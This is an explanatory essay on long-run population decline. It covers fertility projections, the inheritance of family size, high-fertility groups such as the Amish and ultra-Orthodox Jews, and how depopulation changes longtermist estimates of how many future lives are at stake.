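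The extra years of life come after the age at which women have children. They keep each person in the population for longer but don't make the next generation any larger, so the growth rate, r, hardly changes. The one-third increase in lifespan raises the population by more than a third because the additional old people belong to earlier, larger generations.

Longer lives might also lead people to have children later. If the average age of mothers rose from 30 to 40, a population with a TFR of 1.5 would halve in 82 years instead of 62, but it would still shrink towards zero. If nobody died, the population would stop shrinking, but it could not grow beyond a fixed limit because the total number of future births would be finite.

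### A later rebound leaves a smaller population

Fertility returns to replacement in the UN's 2004 medium scenario, but none of the projections described so far shows how much the date of such a return matters. *Long-term population projections*, by the economist Dean Spears and three co-authors, follows the UN's 2022 medium projection, without migration, until 2100. Each country's birth rates then move by 3 per cent every five years towards a common long-run TFR, and life expectancy rises to 100.

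In their first set of scenarios, fertility never recovers. With a long-run TFR of 1.2, roughly the level in East Asia, world population drops below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. Basten and colleagues use a slightly higher TFR, 1.25, but their projected population is already close to 1 billion in 2200. It gets there more than a century earlier mostly because they assume the world reaches low fertility by 2050, while the later paper assumes this happens only in the 22nd century.

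In the second set, fertility starts to rise towards replacement in 2125, 2150 or 2175, and the population then stabilises. About 8 billion people remain if the rise starts in 2125, but a delay until 2175 can leave as few as 2 to 4 billion, depending on how far fertility had fallen.

Spears and his co-authors find that at a TFR of 1.66, the American level in 2020, waiting another 30 years to return to replacement fertility makes the final population 19 per cent smaller. The formula gives the same figure. Replacement fertility is about 2.05, so r is 1.66 ÷ 2.05 = 0.81, and one more generation of decline reduces the final population by 19 per cent. Each year of delay reduces it by about 0.7 per cent. At a TFR of 1.2, a 30-year delay would reduce it by 41 per cent.

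For the population to recover, fertility would have to stay above replacement for generations. A population that had halved would need a total fertility rate of about 3 to return to its earlier size in two generations, or about 2.6 to do so in a century.

These scenarios show how much the timing of a rebound would matter, but Spears and his co-authors deliberately attach no probabilities to them. They also warn that the cohort-component method was not designed to show what would happen once humanity became very small.

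### Have four-fifths of all births already happened?

About 120 billion people have been born so far. *Long-term population projections* finds that if the world TFR settles at 1.66 and never recovers, 26 billion more will be born, which would mean about four-fifths of all births have already happened. Geruso and Spears give this share for other long-run TFRs, and the number of future births can be calculated from it.

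| Long-run TFR | Share of all births already past | Births still to come (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 77% | 36 |
| 1.66 | 82% | 26 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 21 |
| 1.2 | 86% | about 20 |
| 1.0 | 86% | about 20 |

The lower TFRs give similar results because the scenarios are identical until 2100, and over 9 billion of the births happen before then. Fertility also takes decades to fall to the lowest levels.

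We can check these figures with the finite sum. If 3.5 billion people are born between 2070 and 2100 and the TFR stays at 1.66, later births total 3.5 × 1.66 ÷ (2.05 − 1.66), or about 15 billion. Adding the births before 2100 gives about 24 billion, close to the paper's 26 billion.

At a TFR of 1.9, the same calculation gives about 54 billion future births, and at 2.0 about 150 billion, spread over thousands of years. In the latter case, fewer than half of all human births would already have happened. Geruso and Spears say that any TFR much below 2 leads to much the same end. This is true of the levels in their table, but the total is very sensitive to whether fertility settles at 1.8 or 2.0.

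The four-fifths figure also requires that fertility never returns to replacement. A stable population of 8 billion with a life expectancy of 100 years has 80 million births a year, so it would take 1,500 years to equal all the births so far. A population of 2 billion would take 6,000 years. Even a late rebound could therefore put most births in the future if it lasted.

In July 2025 Spears, Vyas and colleagues corrected the source given for the historical population figures in the paper's main chart. They had credited the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, but the figures follow estimates from Our World in Data. Professor Philip N. Cohen had pointed out the mistake. The correction doesn't affect the projections after 2100.

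### Could low fertility alone end in extinction?

In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) project that the last humans could die by 2394. They start from the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. They assume that this ratio falls by another 7.5 per cent every five years and that death rates at each age stay the same.

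In the next table, the last column translates their assumption into an approximate TFR by reducing the present 2.25 at the same pace.

| Year | World population | Approximate TFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion | 2.25 |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion | 1.0 |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion | 0.5 |
| 2174 | 363 million | 0.2 |
| 2224 | 17 million | 0.1 |
| 2274 | 273,000 | 0.05 |
| 2324 | 1,694 | no births |
| 2394 | 0 | no births |

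In this scenario, fertility falls towards zero, which is very different from staying low. The world average would be below South Korea's 2023 rate of 0.72 children per woman by about 2100, and would fall to about 0.1 by 2224. This path is based only on one five-year change, over a period that included the pandemic. When Swanson and Tayman repeated the calculation with UN data, they got an extinction date of 2430.

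Swanson and Tayman's other scenario has no births anywhere after 2024, and the last people die by 2134. They call it unrealistic, but it shows how quickly a lack of births could cause extinction. They also suggest that extinction could come several decades earlier in both scenarios, because an elderly population would have no younger workers to care for it and keep the economy running.

Swanson and Tayman say that their calculation is deterministic and recommend testing other paths. But they write that extinction "will happen", since they consider a return to replacement fertility implausible. Their projection can't support this prediction, because it assumes the continuing fall in fertility that leads to extinction.

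If fertility stays constant, extinction takes far longer. Going from 10 billion people to one requires ten tenfold falls, which would take about 1,200 years at a TFR of 1.2, 2,000 years at 1.5 and 4,500 years at 1.8. The population would fall to a few hundred million much sooner. At a TFR of 1.5, it would go from 10 billion to 300 million in a little over 300 years. Evidence that low fertility could last for three centuries would therefore not be enough reason to expect extinction.

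Extrapolating high fertility over centuries gives equally extreme results. In 2004 the UN calculated that if every country's fertility stayed at its late-1990s level, the world would have 134 trillion people in 2300. Basten and colleagues found that a constant TFR of 5 in sub-Saharan Africa would give the region 355 billion people by 2200, and called the number impossible. Nobody expects such growth, because death rates or birth rates would change long before then. People might also change their behaviour if the population were shrinking towards zero.

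At a TFR of 1.5, low fertility alone would take about seventy generations to cause extinction, and several conditions would have to hold throughout. Fertility in England and Wales has been below replacement since 1973, which is fewer than two generations.

For fertility to stay below replacement, people would have to keep having small families in societies very unlike today's. With a long-run TFR of 1.2 and a life expectancy of 100, Spears and his co-authors calculate that there would be 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times the ratio in Japan in 2019. There would also be far more land and housing per person. Today's low birth rates are little guide to how many children people would have in such conditions. They might have even fewer than today, for example if caring for old people took up much of their time.

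Governments and communities would also have to fail to raise fertility throughout that time. Their weak record so far makes failure over the next few decades quite likely, but they have tried only modest policies, in countries that were in no danger of disappearing. Geruso and Spears, who take depopulation very seriously, write that "there is something silly about following the projection down forever". They worry more that some other disaster could more easily destroy a much smaller population.

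Finally, no lasting group anywhere could have fertility above replacement. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because even a very small group that kept growing would eventually outnumber everyone else.

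## Could groups with many children reverse the decline?

If children from large families tend to have large families themselves, such families will make up a growing share of the population, and average fertility will rise. This is the main argument against a decline lasting centuries, and it doesn't depend on policy or on most people changing their minds. The economist Robin Hanson reports in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that this argument has made many people, including his colleague Bryan Caplan, confident that population won't fall for long.

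Suppose one woman has one child and another has three, for an average of two. Three of the four children grow up in the larger family, so the average child comes from a family of (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.5 children. The next generation will average 2.5 children if all four have as many as their mothers did, but two again if the size of the family they grew up in doesn't affect how many they have.

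### Heritable fertility in the UN's model

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) added this effect to the UN's projections. They did not change the decline phase, but they replaced the post-transition formula, which moves fertility towards a long-run level, with the breeder's equation. Animal breeders use this equation to predict how much a trait will change from one generation to the next.

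change in TFR over five years = (h² ÷ g) × (θ − f)

- f is the present TFR.
- θ is the average size of the families that children grow up in, which is 2.5 in the example above.
- h² is heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genetic differences between people.
- g is the number of five-year steps in a generation.

They set heritability (h²) at 0.3 and g at 6. Most estimates of heritability come from studies of twins. If identical twins are more alike in their number of children than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason. Studies of modern populations mostly give values between 0.2 and 0.4.

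| | UN's formula | Heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American TFR, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | about 800 million |

These results depend heavily on Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random events produce when they occur independently at a constant rate. Under that distribution, θ is always 1 higher than f. The expected TFR therefore rises by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 every five years indefinitely, whatever its level.

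Actual family sizes may vary less than this. In general, θ − f equals the variance of family size divided by its mean. Geruso and Spears illustrate an average of about 1.66 with nine women, of whom one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. In that group θ − f is 0.4, so fertility would rise by 0.12 per generation instead of 0.3. Family sizes vary more in a real population than in their example, and the true rise is probably between 0.12 and 0.3.

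At 0.05 children per woman every five years, this forecast implied that fertility in countries past the transition would rise by about 0.1 during the 2010s. Instead, it fell in most of them, by more than half a child per woman in Finland. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), an earlier paper, proposed that the rise in rich countries' fertility at that time was the start of a return to above-replacement levels. Most of that rise occurred because the postponement of births slowed, and much of it has since reversed.

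Collins and Page's projection assumes that no new technology or way of life will push fertility down, though they say that one might. Their result is best read as an estimate of one upward pressure, of at most about 0.1 children per woman per decade. The world TFR has fallen by about 0.3 per decade since 1990, so other changes have had a considerably stronger effect.

### Why didn't selection prevent the decline?

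Natural selection has always favoured people with more surviving children, so it is puzzling that fertility could fall so far.

Collins and Page answer that selection used to act on different traits. Before modern contraception, most couples had many children whether or not they especially wanted them. Selection had already removed most genes that simply reduced births, so the heritability of fertility was close to zero. Once people could choose, differences in their desire for children and in traits such as conscientiousness began to affect how many they had. Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of women's fertility rose from near zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 as the transition took hold. On this account, selection for wanting children has had only a few generations to work.

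In many places, people from large families also led the decline in fertility. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, studied mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries. In the earlier cohorts, women with many siblings often had fewer children than other women. Better-off parents had once had the most children, and those children got more schooling and were among the first to choose small families. Later in the transition, the usual pattern returned, and women from large families tended to have more children. In populations with a TFR below 3, this raised the TFR by only about 4 per cent, or 0.1 children at a TFR of 2.5.

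Ideas can also spread much faster than genes, because parents pass on their genes only to their own children, while a teacher or a television series can influence thousands of other people's children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models in which a preference for small families takes over a population even though selection strongly favours large ones, as long as people learn enough from their peers.

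Selection seems to favour large families, even if it has been too weak to stop the decline. This would not be so if small families eventually left more descendants because their children were richer and healthier. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this possibility in a modern society. They found that small families had fewer descendants, though those descendants had a higher social position.

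It is harder to say whether the effect of groups with many children will become strong enough to reverse the decline. Collins and Page argue that people in rich countries already have almost complete control over their fertility, yet some still have large families. To lower fertility further, a new influence would have to affect people whom earlier ones did not. This argument is plausible, but it would be more convincing if family background were becoming steadily more important in determining how many children people have.

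The evidence is mixed. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites Victorian data on the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Even at 0.21, a mother's family size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation among daughters. Most later studies of rich countries found that the link between parents' and children's family size grew stronger among people born up to the middle of the twentieth century, or stayed the same. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. The demographer Skirbekk expects low fertility to perpetuate itself, much as in the low fertility trap hypothesis, rather than recover.

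### Inherited preferences and copied lifestyles

Large families can also reproduce themselves through upbringing. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which children take their preferences from their parents but need other people's example to act on them. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes how it works:

- Each person inherits a preference for a large or a small family.
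- Each person also has a set of randomly chosen role models, and can adopt the preferred lifestyle only if at least one of them already has it.
- At the start, almost everyone has a large family, though 80 per cent would prefer a small one.

At the start of the simulation, most people who would like a small family have never seen one. Once a few people have small families, others quickly copy them and fertility drops. But people who choose small families have fewer children to inherit their preference, so the minority who always wanted large families makes up a larger share of each new generation. Fertility falls and then recovers over the simulation's 25 generations, or roughly 750 years.

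In another version of the model, new lifestyles keep appearing and some children's preferences differ from their parents'. Fertility still recovers somewhat, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last if new lifestyles that compete with having children keep appearing quickly.

The two versions differ mainly in whether new lifestyles of this kind keep appearing. Over the past two centuries they have, as mass schooling, paid careers for women and reliable contraception arrived in turn. Collins and Page suggest that very attractive virtual reality might be another. Nobody can show whether such changes will continue for centuries or stop.

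### When a large-family group still shrinks

A high-fertility group grows only if enough of its children stay in it and have large families too. If such a group is 1 per cent of a population, its women have three times as many children as they need to replace themselves (a TFR of a little over 6), and 85 per cent of the children stay, then the group grows to 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 times its size each generation. The majority has a TFR of about 1.4 and shrinks to 0.7 times its size. The next table omits the children who leave the group.

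| Generation | Minority | Majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 107.8 | 16.6 | 124.5 |

The minority outnumbers the majority in the fourth generation, and by the fifth the population is larger than it was at the start. If people who leave the minority join the majority and have children at its rate, the minority still outnumbers the majority in the fourth generation, but the new members keep the majority from dying out, and it settles at about a fifth of the population.

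With lower retention, the result is very different.

| Share of children who stay | Minority's growth per generation | Generation in which it overtakes the majority | Lowest total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | × 2.55 | 4th | 51 |
| 60% | × 1.8 | 5th | 34 |
| 40% | × 1.2 | 9th | 9 |
| One in three | × 1.0 | 13th | 1 |
| 30% | × 0.9 | 19th | 0 |

If fewer than one in three of the minority's children stay in the group, it shrinks too. If 30 per cent stay, the group eventually becomes the majority, but only because the rest of the population shrinks faster.

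Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, state this condition in general terms. If nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside, the population declines in the long run when

p × H < 1

H is the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, and p is the share of those daughters who have large families themselves. In the example, H is 3, so p has to be below one-third.

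If people also move the other way, some of the losses are made up. The population then declines when

p × H < [1 − H × L + L × (H − 1) × q] ÷ (1 − L)

where L is the number of daughters per woman in the low-fertility group and q is the share of them who stay in it. Arenberg and colleagues give an example with H = 1.2, L = 0.33, p = 0.8 and q = 0.75. The left side is 0.96 and the right side is 0.975, so the population shrinks, by about 1.3 per cent per generation. Three-quarters of the people in it end up in the high-fertility group, whose women have more than enough children to replace themselves. Mothers and daughters would also have similar numbers of children. A researcher who found that similarity in survey data might wrongly conclude that growth was bound to return.

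This refutes the claim that inherited fertility guarantees growth. It doesn't rule out a return to growth, because p × H could be well above 1 in some group. Arenberg and colleagues say the outcome depends on facts about actual groups.

### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

The Amish, a Christian group, are well above the threshold. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026. They have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults. With five children, p × H is 0.85 × 5 ÷ 2.05, or about 2.1. Retention would have to fall to 41 per cent before the group stopped growing.

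The college says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its figures since 2017 imply growth of 3.2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the population in 22 years. Growth in the latest year was only 2.5 per cent, but these figures are estimates from almanacs, directories and local correspondents, so a single year is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews in Israel are more numerous and have had even more children. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their number at 1.45 million, or 14.3 per cent of Israel's population, growing by about 4.2 per cent a year. At that rate a population reaches about 3.4 times its size in 30 years, which is roughly what seven children per woman would produce if nobody left. So either few people have left, or newcomers have largely replaced those who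 did.

*State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts only 1.31 million Haredim, using school, residence and other government records to identify them. It also finds slower growth than earlier forecasts assumed. The Yeshiva World's *Chareidim Represent 13.9% Of Israel’s Population But Only 10.5% Of Eligible Voters* (2026) reports the Israeli statistics bureau's share for 2026, which is between the two estimates.

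Ultra-Orthodox fertility fell from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to Cahaner and Malach. In *Israel 2025* (2025), the Taub Center expects completed fertility to drop to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s. It bases this on women now in their twenties, so it could exaggerate the fall if they are having children later. However, Cahaner and Malach find that the age at which ultra-Orthodox women have their first child has changed little over the past decade. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline to the cost of living, women's entry into more demanding jobs and greater concern for their well-being. Other families face much the same pressures.

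At 4.3 children per woman, the ultra-Orthodox would still double each generation if nobody left, and would grow as long as they kept about half their children. At that fertility and with no departures, there would be somewhat over 110 million ultra-Orthodox Jews in 2200, compared with about 1.9 billion if their present growth of 4.2 per cent a year continued.

Neither group can change forecasts for 2100 by much. At their present growth rates, they would together number about 36 million by then, less than half a per cent of the UN's projected world population.

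The two groups' small size matters little over several centuries. They now make up about 0.02 per cent of the world's people. If their numbers were multiplied by 2.55 each generation and everyone else's by 0.7, they would outnumber the rest of the world in the seventh generation, about 200 years from now. That is only three generations later than for the 1 per cent minority, which starts fifty times larger. Even in this very favourable case, world population would first go through a long decline to about 1.5 billion.

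### Would a growing group keep its large families?

Many groups with high fertility in the past have not kept it. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mainly poorer countries, which have 60 per cent of the world's births. They compared how many children women born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s had by age 30, and the number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a city. Women having children later in life can't explain the whole decline, because it also appears at older ages.

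Religion has not been enough to prevent fertility from falling. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, so religious families' higher fertility did not make up for the people who left religion. In Israel, the Taub Center reports that Muslim women now have about 0.4 fewer children than Jewish women, and that Druze and Christian women have about half as many as Jewish women.

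The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox separate themselves from everyone else more than these groups do. In one of the models in Colleran's review, a small-family norm can't lower fertility where people learn little from outsiders. But separation is hard to maintain. The share of ultra-Orthodox adults who use the internet has risen from 28 per cent in 2008 to 69 per cent now, according to Cahaner and Malach.

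Growth itself may also make large families harder to sustain. Only 54 per cent of ultra-Orthodox men have jobs, and ultra-Orthodox households pay about a third as much in income tax and social insurance as other Israeli households. The group is now 14 per cent of the population. The Israel Democracy Institute projects that it will be almost a quarter by 2050, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, and the rest of the country would then find it harder to support these households. The Amish depend less on public money, but they look for affordable farmland and rural isolation. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and land would become scarce long before they numbered a billion, unless the rest of the population had shrunk a great deal.

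It would therefore be a mistake to project either group's present growth over centuries. But world population would eventually grow again if just one group kept p × H above 1 for long enough. Suppose there are 20 candidate groups, including some that don't exist yet, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing this over the next 300 years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. The real probability would be lower, because the same technology or economic change could lower fertility in all of them. Even so, anyone confident that world population will keep shrinking for many centuries has to expect every such group to fail eventually, including those that have so far resisted the changes that lowered fertility almost everywhere else.

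## What does depopulation change in estimates of the long-run future?

Estimates of how many people will ever live usually assume that population stays about constant, or grows, until humanity dies out. If fertility stayed below replacement, the number of people yet to be born on Earth could be thousands of times smaller. Some philosophers use these estimates to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent human extinction, so a lower number could change their conclusions.

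### How writers count future lives

The usual calculation multiplies two numbers:

future lives = lives per century × centuries that humanity survives

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, begins with a future in which people never leave Earth. He assumes 11 billion lives per century, the population that the UN then projected for 2100. He also assumes that humanity lasts another million years, roughly the average lifespan of a hominin species (hominins include humans and our extinct relatives). Over those 10,000 centuries, there would be about 110 trillion lives.

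Newberry concedes that a constant population may look implausible. He still considers 11 billion a cautious figure, because most estimates of how many people Earth could support are above 4 billion and some are in the hundreds of billions. But those estimates concern food, land and energy, and give no reason to think people will have enough children to keep the population at 11 billion.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's figures. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism holds that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The paper lists six possible futures. The numbers are powers of ten, so 10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion.

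| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | neither space settlement nor digital minds |
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | digital minds |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | space settlement |
| Solar System | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | both |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | space settlement |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | both |

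Newberry bases his figures for space on the supply of energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies Earth's population by two billion to estimate the Solar System's. For digital minds, which are conscious computer programs, he assumes that 1 per cent of the available sunlight powers minds that each need about as much energy as a human brain.

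Greaves and MacAskill then estimate the expected number of future lives, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by probability. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument with an estimate of 10¹⁴, for readers who rule out both space settlement and digital minds.

### The Earth-bound case with fewer births

The next table recalculates the Earth-bound case. It keeps the million years, assumes everyone lives 100 years, and changes only the size of the population. The last row uses the projection by Spears and his co-authors, in which the world TFR settles at 1.66 and never recovers.

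| World population | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Stays at 11 billion | 110 trillion |
| Stabilises at 8 billion | 80 trillion |
| Stabilises at 2 billion | 20 trillion |
| Stabilises at 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Never stabilises (TFR of 1.66) | 26 billion |

The last figure is about 4,000 times smaller than the first. Even a population that stabilised at 100 million, about 1 per cent of the projected peak, would have almost 40 times as many future lives as one that never stopped shrinking. The total number of future lives therefore depends much more on whether the decline ever ends than on how far the population falls first.

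By this way of counting, the difference between 100 trillion and 26 billion future lives is large enough to change how money should be spent. Greaves and MacAskill compare preventing extinction with providing insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save about 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) would cut the risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by at least 0.001 percentage points. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that is worth 100 lives per $100, or 4,000 times as much as bednets. With 26 billion at stake, it is worth 0.026 lives per $100, about the same as bednets. The same change lowers their estimate for pandemic preparedness from 0.02 lives per $100 to about 0.000005.

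### Could depopulation close off the future?

Geruso and Spears's chapter, written for longtermists, starts from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which draws future people as stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. A population of ten billion living on Earth for 500 million years would need five million figures. At a constant TFR of 1.66, three would be enough. They point out that MacAskill describes how many people could live if humanity survives, but doesn't consider who would bear and raise so many children. Most of those lives could therefore be lost without any catastrophe if people kept having families of the size that is now normal.

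They worry that a few centuries of low fertility would leave too few people to run a complex economy or survive a disaster, so their argument does not require fertility to stay low forever. They choose 10 million births a year as an arbitrary marker, which is about 7 per cent of the present number. The world last had so few births around 800 BCE.

| Long-run TFR | Year in which births fall below 10 million |
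|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 2270 |

A small population might be in danger, partly because fewer people means less specialisation. Some suggest that a much smaller economy could probably still make toasters, but perhaps not new kinds of vaccine. There would also be fewer people to come up with new ideas.

Some threats, such as an asteroid on course to hit Earth, also cost the same to avert however many people are alive. If everyone had the same income, a tax of 0.1 per cent on 10 billion people would raise twice as much as a tax of 50 per cent on 10 million people.

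Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts are a small part of the danger. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits Earth in the next hundred years. Newberry cites research that puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes at probably less than 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent per century. Researchers derived this figure from how long our species has survived, mostly with a far smaller population than today's and without modern technology. A few centuries with a small population would therefore add little risk of extinction from natural causes.

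Greaves and MacAskill are more worried about threats that people create, such as engineered viruses and advanced AI. Geruso and Spears leave out threats whose likelihood depends on the number of people. A smaller population would include fewer people able to design a dangerous virus but also fewer able to develop a vaccine against it, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

They have a better argument in what they call a "one-way ratchet". People tend to regard the population they are used to as about right, so it may be hard to persuade people in a world of 2 billion that 8 billion would be better. Humanity might then stop the decline but never reverse it. According to the table of Earth-bound futures, stabilising at 2 billion instead of 8 billion would mean 60 trillion fewer lives, even if humanity survived just as long.

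Geruso and Spears don't predict that any of this will happen. *Depopulation and longtermism*, an overview of the published version of the chapter, calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty", like other threats to the long-term future.

### Do estimates of extinction risk neglect birth rates?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists have greatly overestimated the value of preventing extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he argues that they confuse how many people a region could support with how many are likely to live there, a mistake he calls neglecting population dynamics.

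Another mistake is to ignore the risk of extinction in later centuries. Preventing a catastrophe now saves fewer lives if another one is likely to follow. If the risk is the same in every century, humanity survives for an average of (1 − risk) ÷ risk further centuries. With a 20 per cent risk, which is close to what many longtermists estimate for this century, the average is only four centuries.

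The next table combines the two objections. The middle column shows Thorstad's calculation for a constant 10 billion lives per century. The last column applies the same risks to the births in the projection with a TFR of 1.66.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected lives, constant population | Expected lives, TFR of 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | about 19 billion |
| 1% | 1 trillion | about 26 billion |
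| 0.1% | 10 trillion | about 26 billion |

Depopulation reduces the expected number of future lives by more than 99 per cent if the risk of extinction is low, but only by half if the risk is high, because humanity probably won't last long in that case anyway. The birth rate therefore matters most to people who are optimistic about humanity's survival.

Thorstad finds that population dynamics matter even if people settle other stars. He uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which settlers spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending to prevent extinction is better than spending on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. But settlers who find plenty of land have little reason to move on. If each new planet takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves for the next, the threshold falls to about 0.15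 per cent.

Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that low fertility might make population fall indefinitely, but none of their six futures includes such a decline. Thorstad is right that this is a serious gap. However, he relies on Geruso and Spears for his claim that only 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born, and presents it as the result of standard demographic models. The models give that figure only if fertility never returns to replacement, and Raftery and Ševčíková's projection to 2300 is much too uncertain to establish that it won't.

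### Would population recover after a disaster?

Longtermists often argue that extinction is far worse than even a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument in 1984. If 1 per cent survive, they can rebuild, and almost all the people of the future will still be born. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine the assumption that population would recover. They compare disasters by what they call the long-term value ratio:

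long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

The ratio for extinction is 100 ÷ 100 = 1. Suppose a pandemic kills 10 per cent of people. If population soon recovers and only 1 per cent of all present and future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1. If population stays 10 per cent smaller permanently, the ratio is 1. If the loss grows to 15 per cent over time, the ratio is 1.5.

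Alexandrie and Eden use this ratio to measure how much good a longtermist can do with extra money. They assume that governments already divide their spending so that another dollar would save the same number of living people from any threat. Extra money then does the most good when spent on the threat with the most future lives at stake for each present life. If governments instead spend too little on rare disasters, as Greaves and MacAskill believe, preventing extinction could still be the best use of the money.

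Whether population recovers depends on why people have children. Alexandrie and Eden consider three theories:

- **Social norms.** Couples aim for the family size that is usual in their society. The survivors of a disaster don't have extra children to replace the dead, so population is unlikely to recover.
- **The Barro–Becker model.** Parents weigh the cost of children against the lives those children will have. After a pandemic, workers are scarce and wages rise, which makes time spent on children more expensive. With the values that Alexandrie and Eden choose, the long-run loss can be proportionally larger than the original one.
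- **Malthus's theory.** The survivors have more land each, so population recovers.

Only Malthus's theory guarantees a recovery, and Weil's evidence suggests that the theory no longer describes rich countries. Alexandrie explains in a summary of the published version that even under this theory there is no recovery if a disaster destroys people, machinery and natural resources in equal proportion, because each survivor then has as much as before.

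### Depopulation can be reversed

Population decline is importantly different from extinction because a shrinking population can start to grow again at any time before the last few people die. Greaves and MacAskill call extinction a persistent state because the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny.

If growth resumes, the decline hardly affects the total number of future lives. At a TFR of 1.66, population would take about 650 years to fall from 10 billion to 100 million. If it then grew by 0.5 per cent a year, it would reach 11 billion after another 940 years. The decline and recovery together would last less than 0.2 per cent of Newberry's million years and reduce the 110 trillion lives by at most 0.2 per cent.

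Recovery would, however, have to begin before the population died out. At a TFR of 1.66, population would fall from 10 billion to a single person in about 33 centuries. If lasting growth had a 5 per cent chance of beginning in each century, the chance of it beginning within that time would be 82 per cent. If the chance were 0.1 per cent per century, the total chance would be about 3 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that recovery can be likely overall even if it is unlikely in any particular century.

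In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf criticises Spears and Geruso's later book, *After the Spike*, for dismissing the possibility that future generations will come to want more children without intervention. Spears and Geruso don't rule out a reversal in their chapter, but they object to relying on one. Both points are reasonable. No known force pushes fertility back to two children per woman, which is a good reason to expect population decline for several generations. But over thousands of years, a high-fertility group could restart growth even if most people's preferences never changed.

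### A small chance of a huge population

Another reply to Geruso and Spears and to Thorstad is that the largest possible futures determine the average, however unlikely they are. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the TFR stays at 1.66 forever and a 10 per cent chance that population stabilises at 2 billion for a million years. The expected number of future lives is then

0.9 × 26 billion + 0.1 × 20 trillion = about 2 trillion

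If a one-in-a-million chance is moved from the first case to a future in which people settle the Solar System, that adds 10²⁷ ÷ 10⁶ = 10²¹ expected lives, about 500 million times as many as all the other cases combined.

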